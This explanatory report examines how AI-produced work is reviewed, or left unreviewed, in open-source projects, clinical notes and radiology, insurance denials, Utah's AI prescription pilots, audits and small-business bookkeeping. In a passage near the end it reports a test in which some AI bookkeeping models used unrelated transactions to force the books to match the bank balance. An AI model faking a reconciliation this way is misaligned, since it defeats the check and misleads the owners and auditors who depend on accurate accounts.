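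Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and offer to improve. The maintainers who run these projects are often volunteers. AI has made it easy for strangers to send plausible changes, which maintainers then have to check. The project behind FastAPI, a popular tool for building web services, calls low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort", as quoted in *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026).

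For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", or worthless AI-generated work. They found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed about level through July. Maintainers rarely merged these requests and typically closed them within three days.

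Two projects received 42 percent of the flagged requests. One was Click, a largely volunteer-run tool for building command-line programs, which received 291. If each took ten minutes to assess, Click's maintainers spent more than 48 hours on them. A typical flagged request changed only 37 lines, so maintainers probably spent less time reading the code than finding out whether the project needed it.

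Only 76 projects in 10,000 had flagged requests, but this may understate the problem. The search found only requests with a term such as "slop" in the title or a label, and a busy maintainer can close a bad request without marking it. Maintainers can also be wrong about whether AI wrote the code. Most gave no reason for their decision, and some of the reasons given were little more than hunches.

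Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience and found that they didn't reject AI-written changes outright. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it that fitted the project, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these are missing, reviewers have to do that work themselves, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". A polished description no longer proves that the contributor has done the work, because AI can write the description too.

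Maintainers have responded by setting rules for AI-assisted contributions or refusing them. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories, which found AI policies in 118. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 percent required human involvement and 51 percent required disclosure. Disclosure is hard to enforce. Contributors had disclosed using AI in only 14 percent of the requests that Raskin and colleagues studied.

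The most common countermeasures are closing pull requests, blocking users and banning autonomous agents, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026). Blocking users probably has a limited effect, because the 1,786 flagged requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had sent only one. Even if every project had blocked each account immediately after its first flagged request, 60 percent of the requests would still have arrived.

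Other rules put more of the burden on the contributor before a maintainer has to read anything. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes projects that approve contributors in advance, limit how many pull requests each person can send, or no longer accept them. Codeberg, a smaller rival of GitHub, has banned contributions written by large language models, and GitHub has announced new ways for projects to limit outside contributions.

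Paying people to find errors can make verification harder. The volunteer-led project curl, whose software transfers data in billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. It stopped at the end of January 2026, after fewer than one in 20 reports in 2025 proved genuine. Such rewards work only if sending a false report takes effort or carries a penalty, and AI had removed almost all of the effort.

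Strict rules can also drive away useful newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories that estimated that projects merged an 18 percent lower share of one-time contributors' changes than they otherwise would have. Some of the unmerged changes were presumably slop, but some people who would have become maintainers may have given up. *You can contribute if you* (2026) recommends treating bug fixes differently from speculative new features and keeping a route open for beginners.

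Unlike a judge, a maintainer can refuse to read what strangers send, so most slop never gets into the software. The greater danger is that maintainers who spend their free time rejecting slop have less time to check everything else, including changes from regular contributors that they intend to merge. Companies that use the software for free could pay for some of that time, as several did for OpenSSL after Heartbleed, but each is better off if another company pays.

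### Code that researchers can't see

The studies of GitHub repositories cover only public code, but most commercial code is private. A bank may require two people to approve every change, while a startup may let its agents merge their own work, and neither leaves a public record.

AI authorship is often invisible even in public code. Liu and colleagues could identify AI-written commits only when a tool had left its name in them. Programmers who paste in a chatbot's answer usually leave no trace, so some of the apparently human-written code in these comparisons must come from AI, which makes AI and human work look more alike than they are.

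The choice of projects matters even more. Liu and colleagues began with 587,118 repositories that showed signs of AI use and dropped those with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, which left 12,770, or about 2 percent. The cutoff removes abandoned experiments and homework, but it also removes most programs that one person built with AI for a small business or a club. Those programs have the fewest potential reviewers, and some handle other people's data.

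## Medicine: the evidence of clinical studies and payment rules

Most AI work in medicine still needs a clinician's signature. A doctor who signs an AI-written note or scan report is normally responsible for it, and may face a malpractice claim if a careless mistake harms the patient. But few mistakes lead to a claim. In a study of New York hospitals in 1984, fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed one. Doctors also have insurance, and its price depends more on their specialty and location than on how carefully they read what they sign.

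Doctors rarely earn anything extra for checking AI drafts. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays no separate fee for it. American doctors can bill an office visit by the total time they spend on it that day, including paperwork, but if they bill by the complexity of the case, reading a draft carefully adds nothing to the fee. A salaried doctor in a European hospital has to fit the reading into the same working day.

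### Notes that doctors sign

AI scribes listen to an appointment and draft the note for the patient's record. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care, and all six left something out. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians marked 12,999 sentences. About 1.5 percent of the sentences had no basis in the original data, and 44 percent of those could have affected the patient's diagnosis or care. The omission rate was 3.45 percent.

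At those rates, about one 30-sentence note in six would contain a serious invention if the errors were spread evenly, and fewer notes would if the errors were clustered. The study covered 18 experimental setups, some of which presumably performed worse than any product a hospital would buy. Published rates also depend on how researchers define a hallucination. *Beyond human ears* notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions.

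Doctors can easily catch some of an AI scribe's errors because they were in the room. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch cardiology clinic that found its scribe had turned the drug pantoprazole into the Dutch for "plant care". The clinic also caught a line advising a patient to continue chemotherapy, which the scribe had added after the patient mentioned having had cancer. That line would be easier to miss, and an omission is even harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

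If the patient speaks another language, the doctor may have no way to catch an interpreter's error in the notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated appointments with 20 interpreting mistakes, ten in what the patient had said and ten in what the clinician had said. One scribe copied eight of the patient mistakes and three of the clinician mistakes into the notes. The other copied all ten of the patient mistakes and two of the clinician mistakes. Clinicians know what they said, so the mistakes that reached the notes were mostly the ones they couldn't recognize.

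How much doctors edit doesn't reliably show how much they check. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. The scribe's supplier reported what share of the text the physicians had changed, but an unchanged note may be correct or unread. The physicians also rated 356 notes for errors and possible harm, which is more informative but covers less than 5 percent of them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as they examined every note before submitting it. The study measured safety by having them audit a random sample of their own notes, so a clinician who had missed an error was the one checking for it again.

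The Dutch clinic spent about 30 percent less time on documentation per visit. In a randomized trial with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, one AI scribe cut note-writing time by about 10 percent and another produced no clear saving. These figures already include any time the doctors spent checking the notes, so the easiest way for a doctor to save more time is to read less of them.

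Health insurers do read some notes, because a note can justify a higher bill. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) points out that AI-written records can help providers assign billing codes that pay more. An insurer gains much more by finding an examination that the doctor billed for but never did than by finding an error in the patient's listed allergies, which may stay in the record until another doctor relies on it.

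### One radiologist or two

Most organized breast screening programs in Europe already pay two radiologists to read each mammogram, and disagreements are usually settled in a further review, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. The programs could save money by having AI do some of this reading. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarizes three large studies.

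| | Denmark | Sweden (MASAI) | Germany (PRAIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens, without AI | 7.0 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens, with AI | 8.2 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Change in reading workload | −33.5% | −44.3% | Two radiologists still read each scan |

The Swedish study is the strongest evidence because it assigned women to the two methods at random. About 90 percent of the scans in its AI group were each read by only one radiologist, who also saw the AI's assessment. The number of cancers that appear between screening rounds is a better test of whether the program missed dangerous ones than the number found at screening, since some tumors would never have caused harm. In the trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Dropping most of the second readings therefore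 doesn't seem to have caused the program to miss more cancers.

The evidence for screening without a radiologist is weaker. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled tests of AI working alone. Given one scan with cancer and one without, the AI rated the one with cancer as more suspicious about 89 percent of the time. In a new program, the figure could plausibly be from 73 to 96 percent, so each program would need to test the AI on its own patients first.

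American clinics have less to save because one radiologist per scan is already the norm in the United States, and a 44 percent cut from two readings still leaves 1.1. AI can improve that radiologist's accuracy, but in a study cited by *ESR Essentials*, reading a scan took about two and a half minutes with or without it. Someone then has to pay for the extra accuracy. From 2002, Medicare paid extra for an older kind of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and most clinics adopted it. A 2015 study of more than 600,000 mammograms found that radiologists were no more accurate with it. More recently, RadNet, a chain of imaging centers, has offered patients an AI reading for $40, which few insurers cover. This is one of the rare cases in which the person who would be harmed by an error pays for the check directly.

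A few systems do work without a person reading the images. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. American doctors have had a billing code for such tests since 2021, and the company that makes IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance. Because the system looks for only one disease, its accuracy could be measured before anyone relied on it.

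### Whether a signature is a check

A signature protects patients only if the person signing would notice a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

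| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

So more than half of the wrong suggestions led even the most experienced group to a wrong rating. No patient was at risk in the study, and a radiologist would have more to lose in clinical practice. But AI errors are also rarer in practice than the study's 12 in 40, which probably makes them easier to miss.

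*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis task in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without advice. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians followed a language model even when it was wrong.

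These results are consistent with the Swedish trial, because a radiologist can copy some of the AI's mistakes and still do better overall if the AI is right often enough. But they suggest that a hospital shouldn't count a radiologist's signature as a second, independent opinion. To get one, the hospital could have the radiologist record a judgment before seeing the AI's and send disagreements to someone else, much as European programs already do with two human readers. That takes more time than approving a draft, and most payment schemes don't cover it.

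### What regulators check

American regulation relies partly on the same human check. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from the FDA's device rules, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Software that analyzes scans isn't exempt, and its maker needs the FDA's permission before selling it. The rules generally don't cover AI scribes that only draft notes.

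In the European Union, an outside body must assess most diagnostic software before sale. The AI Act's extra duties for high-risk medical devices don't apply yet. After sale, manufacturers in both the EU and the United States must monitor how their products perform and report serious incidents. Neither system routinely sends anyone to compare a sample of a hospital's AI reports with its scans. A manufacturer can report only the failures it learns about, so a missed tumor that everyone attributes to bad luck won't appear in its data.

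### Denials that few people appeal

Many insurers require prior authorization, which means doctors must get approval before a treatment. KFF cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in which 84 percent used AI or machine learning, for tasks that included these decisions. Insurers' denial rates ranged from 2 to 25 percent in 2025 (Hughes, 2026, *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*). Differences between patients and treatments may explain some of that range.

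Few patients challenge a denial, though those who do often win. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 percent of those. The figures include decisions made without AI. They can't show how many of the other 2.8 million denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

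A wrong denial can therefore be profitable. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $5,000 treatment. If 12 percent of patients appeal and every appeal succeeds, the insurer saves an average of $4,400 per wrong denial, before the cost of handling appeals and treating anyone who gets sicker. A wrong approval costs it the full $5,000. On these numbers, the insurer has reason to check its AI's approvals but little reason to check its denials.

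Laws that require human review are meant to correct this. Under Medicare Advantage rules, a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, privately managed plans must have a qualified individual make the decision. California requires a qualified practitioner to review such decisions (*state ai health tracker*). Arizona was one of four states that passed similar bills in 2025 (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). By April 2026, only nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions, Digital Health Insights reports. Connecticut has since issued rules for its state employees' plans (Golvala, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*, 2026).

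These state laws probably don't cover most Americans with insurance through an employer. Their employers usually pay the claims themselves, and the federal law ERISA overrides most state insurance rules for such plans. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, describes ERISA's remedies as notoriously limited. A patient who wins in court generally gets the benefit the plan already owed, but no compensation for harm from the delay. Sausser and Rayasam (2026) report in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that many insurers promised in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials, but some declined to sign an updated pledge a year later.

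A required reviewer may also do very little. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors approved the denials in batches.

Medicare is testing AI for some prior authorizations in six states. It pays the technology companies a share of the spending they prevent, but a clinician must confirm each denial. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, quotes a description of the trial as "horrendous".

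The EU's more general data protection rules usually let people demand human intervention when a fully automated decision significantly affects them, but only those who ask get it.

AI may also strengthen the check on insurers by helping patients appeal. KFF describes tools that write appeal letters for patients, some of them free. If half of the wrongly refused patients appealed instead of 12 percent, the insurer in the example would save $2,500 per wrong denial, which is still a profit but a much smaller one.

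### Prescriptions without a signature

Since January 2026, Utah has been testing a chatbot from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions. It handles about 190 common drugs but can't renew controlled substances or start new treatments. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces human review in three stages. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company has described a lighter second stage, in which it would sample 10 percent of cases.

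The price helps explain why physicians have to review a smaller share of renewals. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic initially charged $4 per renewal to cover identity checks and medical records. Two minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour would cost $5, which is more than the fee. Reviewing one renewal in ten would reduce the average cost to 50 cents per renewal.

In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician to review those cases agreed 91 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 97 percent after a second physician reviewed the disagreements. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 percent of the cases it referred to them. A second Utah pilot, run by Legion, must reach more than 98 percent agreement to leave its first stage, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's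 first-stage results would not have met that standard, though the two companies may count agreement differently.

The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys have failed since the last prescription and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI and the physician can agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that pharmacy records lack recent test results, and that this matters most for long-term illness. It recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full records. The first 250 patients are also too few to reliably reveal rare harms, since a fault that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 78 percent chance of harming none of them.

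However, doctors covering for colleagues often approve ordinary renewals in batches, with little attention to recent tests, according to the same memorandum. Replacing such an approval with a chatbot's questions about side effects might not reduce checking. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board still asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

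It is less clear who pays if a renewal harms someone. Doctronic's terms of service said it couldn't be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's AI office proposed removing both limits for renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a renewal.

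A draft Utah bill from November 2026 would hold the company responsible as a health care provider and leave malpractice claims open, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). It also defines "meaningful review" as an evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Approving denials or renewals in batches would presumably fail that test. The bill would still let AI act without such a review, but the company couldn't present a quick signature as one.

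Utah went further in October, approving a pilot in which AI writes initial prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

### Health questions with no clinician

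Far more people ask chatbots about their health than use Utah's pilots. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. If clinicians spent two minutes checking one answer for each person, about 167,000 of them would need to work eight hours a day.

No one has much reason to pay reviewers to check a chatbot's medical answers. The user pays little or nothing, health insurers don't reimburse the review, and no doctor has signed anything that could lead to a malpractice claim. Developers tell users to consult a professional. The FDA told Perrone that it had not authorized any AI chatbot, and it has indicated that it will regulate them very little. A user who delays treatment because of a bad answer bears most of the harm and may never learn that the answer was bad.

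Accuracy depends on the user as well as the model. In an Oxford study of 1,298 people in Britain, published in 2026, AI models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of test cases when given the full description. People who described the same cases to the models in their own words named a relevant condition in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people without AI. Those using AI often left out important details or didn't follow its advice. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But in a 2026 test by researchers at Mount Sinai, ChatGPT Health, a version made for medical questions, underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of emergencies.

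By the time Doctronic made its proposal to Utah, its free chatbot had handled more than 14 million conversations, and users could add a video visit with a doctor for $39. Such a visit is one form a paid check might take. In a study by the company's own scientists, the chatbot's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. Users can't tell whether a clinician would disagree with the diagnosis they were given, and those whom the chatbot has wrongly reassured will see the least reason to pay for a visit.

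## Finance: the evidence of audits and supervision

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the mistake, including one assigned to check the payment. About 90 minutes later, a third noticed that the bank's balances looked wrong, and Citigroup reversed the entry before any money left the bank. AI had no known part in the mistake.

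A wrong number in a bank's books usually conflicts with another number somewhere and tends to lose someone money, whereas a patient may never learn that a chatbot's diagnosis was wrong. A bank has reason to read a company's accounts closely, because it may not get its money back if it lends on the basis of false ones. A short seller can profit by proving that accounts are false. The law also requires companies to pay auditors and provides for government supervisors, so accounts have more paid readers than most medical notes or computer programs.

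The simplest of these checks is reconciliation. When two banks trade a bond, each records the price and the quantity, and software compares the records. If one bank has recorded 10,000 bonds and the other 1,000, their staff have to find out why before the trade settles. Most US securities now settle one business day after the trade. In the EU, financial firms that have at least 500 derivative contracts with each other must compare their records every business day. If an AI agent enters a trade wrongly, comparison with the other bank's records will usually expose the error within a day or so. It can't show that the trade was a bad idea, or that both banks took the same wrong price from the same supplier.

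### Controls, audits and what they cost

Companies check their own accounts through internal controls. When a supplier sends an invoice for $50,000, one employee confirms that the goods arrived, another approves the payment, and a third compares the company's records with its bank statement at the end of the month. If an AI agent approves payments instead, it becomes one of the controls the company has to test.

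An outside auditor then tests the controls, traces a sample of invoices to deliveries and payments, asks banks to confirm balances, and questions the managers' estimates. The auditor's opinion covers only material errors, those large enough to affect an investor's decisions. A common rule of thumb sets the limit at 5 percent of pre-tax profit, so at a company that earns $100 million before tax, the auditor could miss a $2 million error and still have done the job properly.

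Sampling also misses rare errors. If a company has 100,000 invoices and one in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 60 has only a 6 percent chance of including a faulty one.

The best evidence on what such checks are worth comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 404, managers of public companies must assess their internal controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must assess them too. The SEC expected the managers' part to cost about $91,000 per company. In a 2005 survey of large companies, the average first-year cost of complying with the whole section was $4.36 million. After the SEC simplified the rules in 2007, the average cost for companies that needed the auditor's assessment fell by 19 percent, to $2.33 million, according to the SEC's own later survey.

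Peter Iliev, an economist, compared companies just above and just below the size at which the early rules applied. He found that the rules led companies to report earnings more cautiously but reduced the market value of small companies. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that small companies exempt from the auditor's assessment saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. The two studies' findings may differ largely because the second covers the cheaper rules. Its estimate of lost earnings is also less certain than its estimate of fee savings. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, when a company lost its exemption.

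### Bank models with and without a second opinion

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April, describes how to check these models. For example, a bank might have a formula that estimates the chance that a mortgage borrower will default. Before the bank uses it, experts independent enough to be objective examine its assumptions and data. They then compare its predictions with what happens. If it predicted that 2 percent of borrowers would default and 4 percent do, the bank considers adjusting or replacing it. The regulators call this kind of criticism "effective challenge" and want the critics to have enough standing in the bank to force a change.

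The 2026 guidance replaced rules from 2011 and is looser in some ways. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It applies to the formula that scores the mortgage, but not to a chatbot that writes the memo recommending the loan. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the chatbot still falls under banks' general duty to manage their risks. The regulators said they would ask for information on how banks use such AI, but that request was still planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

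A bank that keeps the mortgage has its own reason to check the memo, because it loses money if the borrower can't pay. That reason is weaker if the bank plans to sell the loan, as many American lenders did before the 2008 financial crisis.

### When the auditor uses AI

Auditors are paid to check other people's work, so their use of AI is a good test of whether paid checkers keep checking once a machine does part of their job. The evidence is mostly about procedures. The *Thematic Review* (2025) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, examined how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools. All six tested tools before releasing them, but none formally measured whether the tools made audits better or worse. When firms monitored a tool, they mainly counted how many teams used it, typically to manage software licenses. They generally didn't monitor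 whether staff used only approved tools, and relied on restricting what staff could download.

Those findings describe 2024, when the firms used generative AI mainly for chatbots and other office help. By July 2026, some firms were using it to perform audit procedures and write up the results, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). No audit regulator appears to have published an error rate for this work.

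Under the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), people may review AI output less closely if the tool has consistently done well in tests and staff know how to use it, but may need to review it more closely if staff write their own prompts. This is close to Lijo's advice to skip checks only after a run of audited drafts. This approach works only if firms keep measuring how well a tool performs after its release, which the 2025 review found they weren't doing. The FRC used an AI tool to convert this guidance from a PDF into a web page, and warned that no human had verified the result. That seems a reasonable risk, since anyone who doubts a sentence can check the PDF.

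KPMG has gone further than most firms in testing AI on a whole audit. Ingham (2026), in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250*, reports that dozens of AI agents examined the accounts of a large listed British company while KPMG's staff did the normal audit. KPMG's head of audit in Britain said the two agreed "in most cases", and that people were still essential. The Irish Times' *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reports that the AI asked better questions about some parts of the company's finances. Running both audits is a good way to find an AI's mistakes, but a firm that paid for both every year would save nothing. In its public account, KPMG doesn't say how often the two disagreed, or which was right when they did.

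The pilot's main attraction is that AI can examine every transaction instead of a sample. In the example of 100,000 invoices, an AI that caught all 100 faulty ones but also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce about 1,100 warnings. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take staff more than 180 hours, compared with ten hours for a sample of 60. The auditor would find far more errors, but only if someone paid for those hours. The FRC also cautions that AI evidence about a whole set of records may be less conclusive for each item than traditional testing.

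Clients may want the savings from AI for themselves. KPMG's global organization pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton, for a lower fee, arguing that AI had made audits cheaper, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). Grant Thornton's fee fell from $416,000 to $357,000. Such cuts are still unusual, since average audit fees rose in all but one of the European countries in a recent survey. If lower fees become normal, the hours people spend reviewing AI's work will be an obvious thing for audit firms to cut.

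Companies are also using AI to write the documents that auditors read. City AM's *AI-enhanced deception* quotes the head of the audit firm MHA as saying that finance teams increasingly use it to draft explanations and technical papers, including early views on accounting treatment. If an auditor uses a similar model to assess such a paper, the model may repeat the paper's mistake and so appear to confirm it.

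### Who checks the auditors

Unlike most professionals who check AI work, auditors of listed companies have inspectors who re-examine some of their files. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this. It counts an audit as seriously deficient if the auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support the audit opinion, even if the company's accounts were right.

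| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with serious deficiencies | EY's audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

These figures come from *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The post calculates that the drop in 2025 was very unlikely to be chance, and suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. The SEC has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. EY credits its results to simpler procedures, better training and other changes, and says they don't reflect the AI tools it introduced in 2026.

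Other countries' results give the suspicion some support. A worldwide survey of audit regulators recorded a slight rise in problems in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*. Canadian inspectors found at least one significant problem at each of the Big Four that year, according to Wealth Professional's *'Big Four' audit firms face significant regulator findings in Canadian inspections*. But regulators differ in how they choose files and define problems, and British results for the same four firms were good.

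The FRC inspected 116 audits in its latest cycle and judged 79 percent good or in need of only limited improvement. The share was at least 89 percent at each of the Big Four, but only 46 percent (six of 13 audits) outside the six largest firms. Smaller firms are also more likely to buy their AI tools from outside suppliers and may have fewer experts to test them.

The inspectors found the most problems in audits of impairment, where a company has to decide whether an asset, such as a business it bought, is still worth the value recorded in its accounts. They faulted 49 percent of the cases they examined, most often because the auditor hadn't properly challenged the managers' assumptions. An AI that reads every invoice won't help much with that. It could point out that the managers expect sales to grow twice as fast as they ever have, but someone still has to decide whether the forecast is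 believable.

Outsiders can see only part of what inspectors find. American law requires the PCAOB to leave some criticisms out of its public reports, and to keep its investigations confidential until they are settled or otherwise final. The FRC also reports much of its supervision privately. Inspectors may already have caught, without the public knowing, audit teams signing off on AI work that nobody read.

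This secrecy makes it harder to compare the firms' audits with their marketing reports. Like KPMG, EY has withdrawn a published report containing AI errors, and it stressed that the report wasn't client work, according to MY-CPE's *EY withdraws report after researchers spot AI hallucinations*. The firms may well check audits more carefully than marketing reports, since an inspector might open the file and investors might sue. But outsiders can't see an audit file to check it, as they can the citations in a marketing report.

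### Investment advice and research

Supervision is much weaker when people ask a chatbot what to do with their savings. In a 2025 survey of 11,000 retail investors by the trading platform eToro, 13 percent said they already used tools such as ChatGPT to choose or change their investments. In most rich countries, a human adviser needs a license and can owe compensation for unsuitable advice, while a general-purpose chatbot usually has no license and no duty to the customer.

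In a 2025 test, the British consumer group Which? asked several chatbots how to invest an annual tax-free allowance of £25,000, when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both answered without correcting the figure. A user who already believes the wrong figure has no reason to check it, even though looking up the limit takes only a minute. Newer models may do better.

Some bad advice never produces a visible error. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fund that charges one percentage point a year more than an equivalent one. If the investments earn 6 percent a year before that extra charge, someone who puts in $10,000 will have about $14,000 less after 30 years. They will still have made a profit, and their account statements won't show what the cheaper fund would have earned.

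Regulators have so far acted mainly against companies that exaggerated their use of AI. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 over such claims. Those cases protect customers from false advertising, but they don't involve checking the advice itself.

Professional research has more protection, at least when a broker publishes it. In the United States, a qualified supervisor generally has to approve a research report before it goes to retail investors. Other analysts follow the same companies, and each quarter's results show whose forecasts were wrong. Internal notes, like the brief in Lijo's example, may have no reader but the boss. Since 2024, Morgan Stanley has given its bankers and traders an AI tool that searches and summarizes its research. There is no public data on how often they open the original reports. Ahuja's tests suggest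 that they can't rely on an AI's confidence scores to decide which answers to check.

### Small companies' books and everyone's taxes

Most small companies don't need an audit. In Britain, a company can generally avoid one if it meets two of three conditions: sales of at most £15 million, assets of at most £7.5 million, and at most 50 employees. Private American companies usually have one only if a lender or investor insists.

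AI seems to help with bookkeeping when an accountant stays involved. Choi and Xie (2025) studied 79 small and medium-sized companies and found that those using AI accounting software finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. Experienced accountants stepped in when the AI had low confidence in an entry. Results were worse in a 2025 test without an accountant, in which Penrose, an accounting software company, asked several AI models to keep a real company's books month after month. The best models did well at first, but small errors built up over the year. When the books didn't match the bank balance, some models used unrelated transactions to make them match. The model makers and Penrose may have improved on this since, but a matching balance is weak evidence that the books are right if the AI that keeps them can also adjust them.

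Even an honest match misses many errors. If the AI records the owner's $5,000 holiday as business travel, the bank balance in the books is still correct. But the company's tax bill is too low, so the owner benefits from the error and has little reason to complain.

Tax authorities check income cheaply when someone else reports it. American employers send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a record of each worker's wages, and a computer compares it with the worker's return. The IRS estimates that, from 2014 to 2016, people failed to report about 1 percent of wages, but 55 percent of income for which it had little or no information from anyone else, such as the earnings of many self-employed people. Much of this underreporting was deliberate, so the difference doesn't measure honest mistakes. It does suggest that the IRS will usually catch an AI's errors about wages but often miss its errors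 about a self-employed person's expenses.

The IRS has audited only about 0.4 percent of individual returns in recent years, and it lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025. Suppose an AI wrongly claims a deduction that saves a taxpayer $1,000. If the IRS finds the error, the taxpayer has to repay the money and may owe a 20 percent penalty. At a 0.4 percent chance of an audit, the expected cost is less than $5. If the AI instead overlooks a deduction that would have saved $1,000, the taxpayer loses the whole amount and has good reason to look for the error, but may not know the deduction exists.

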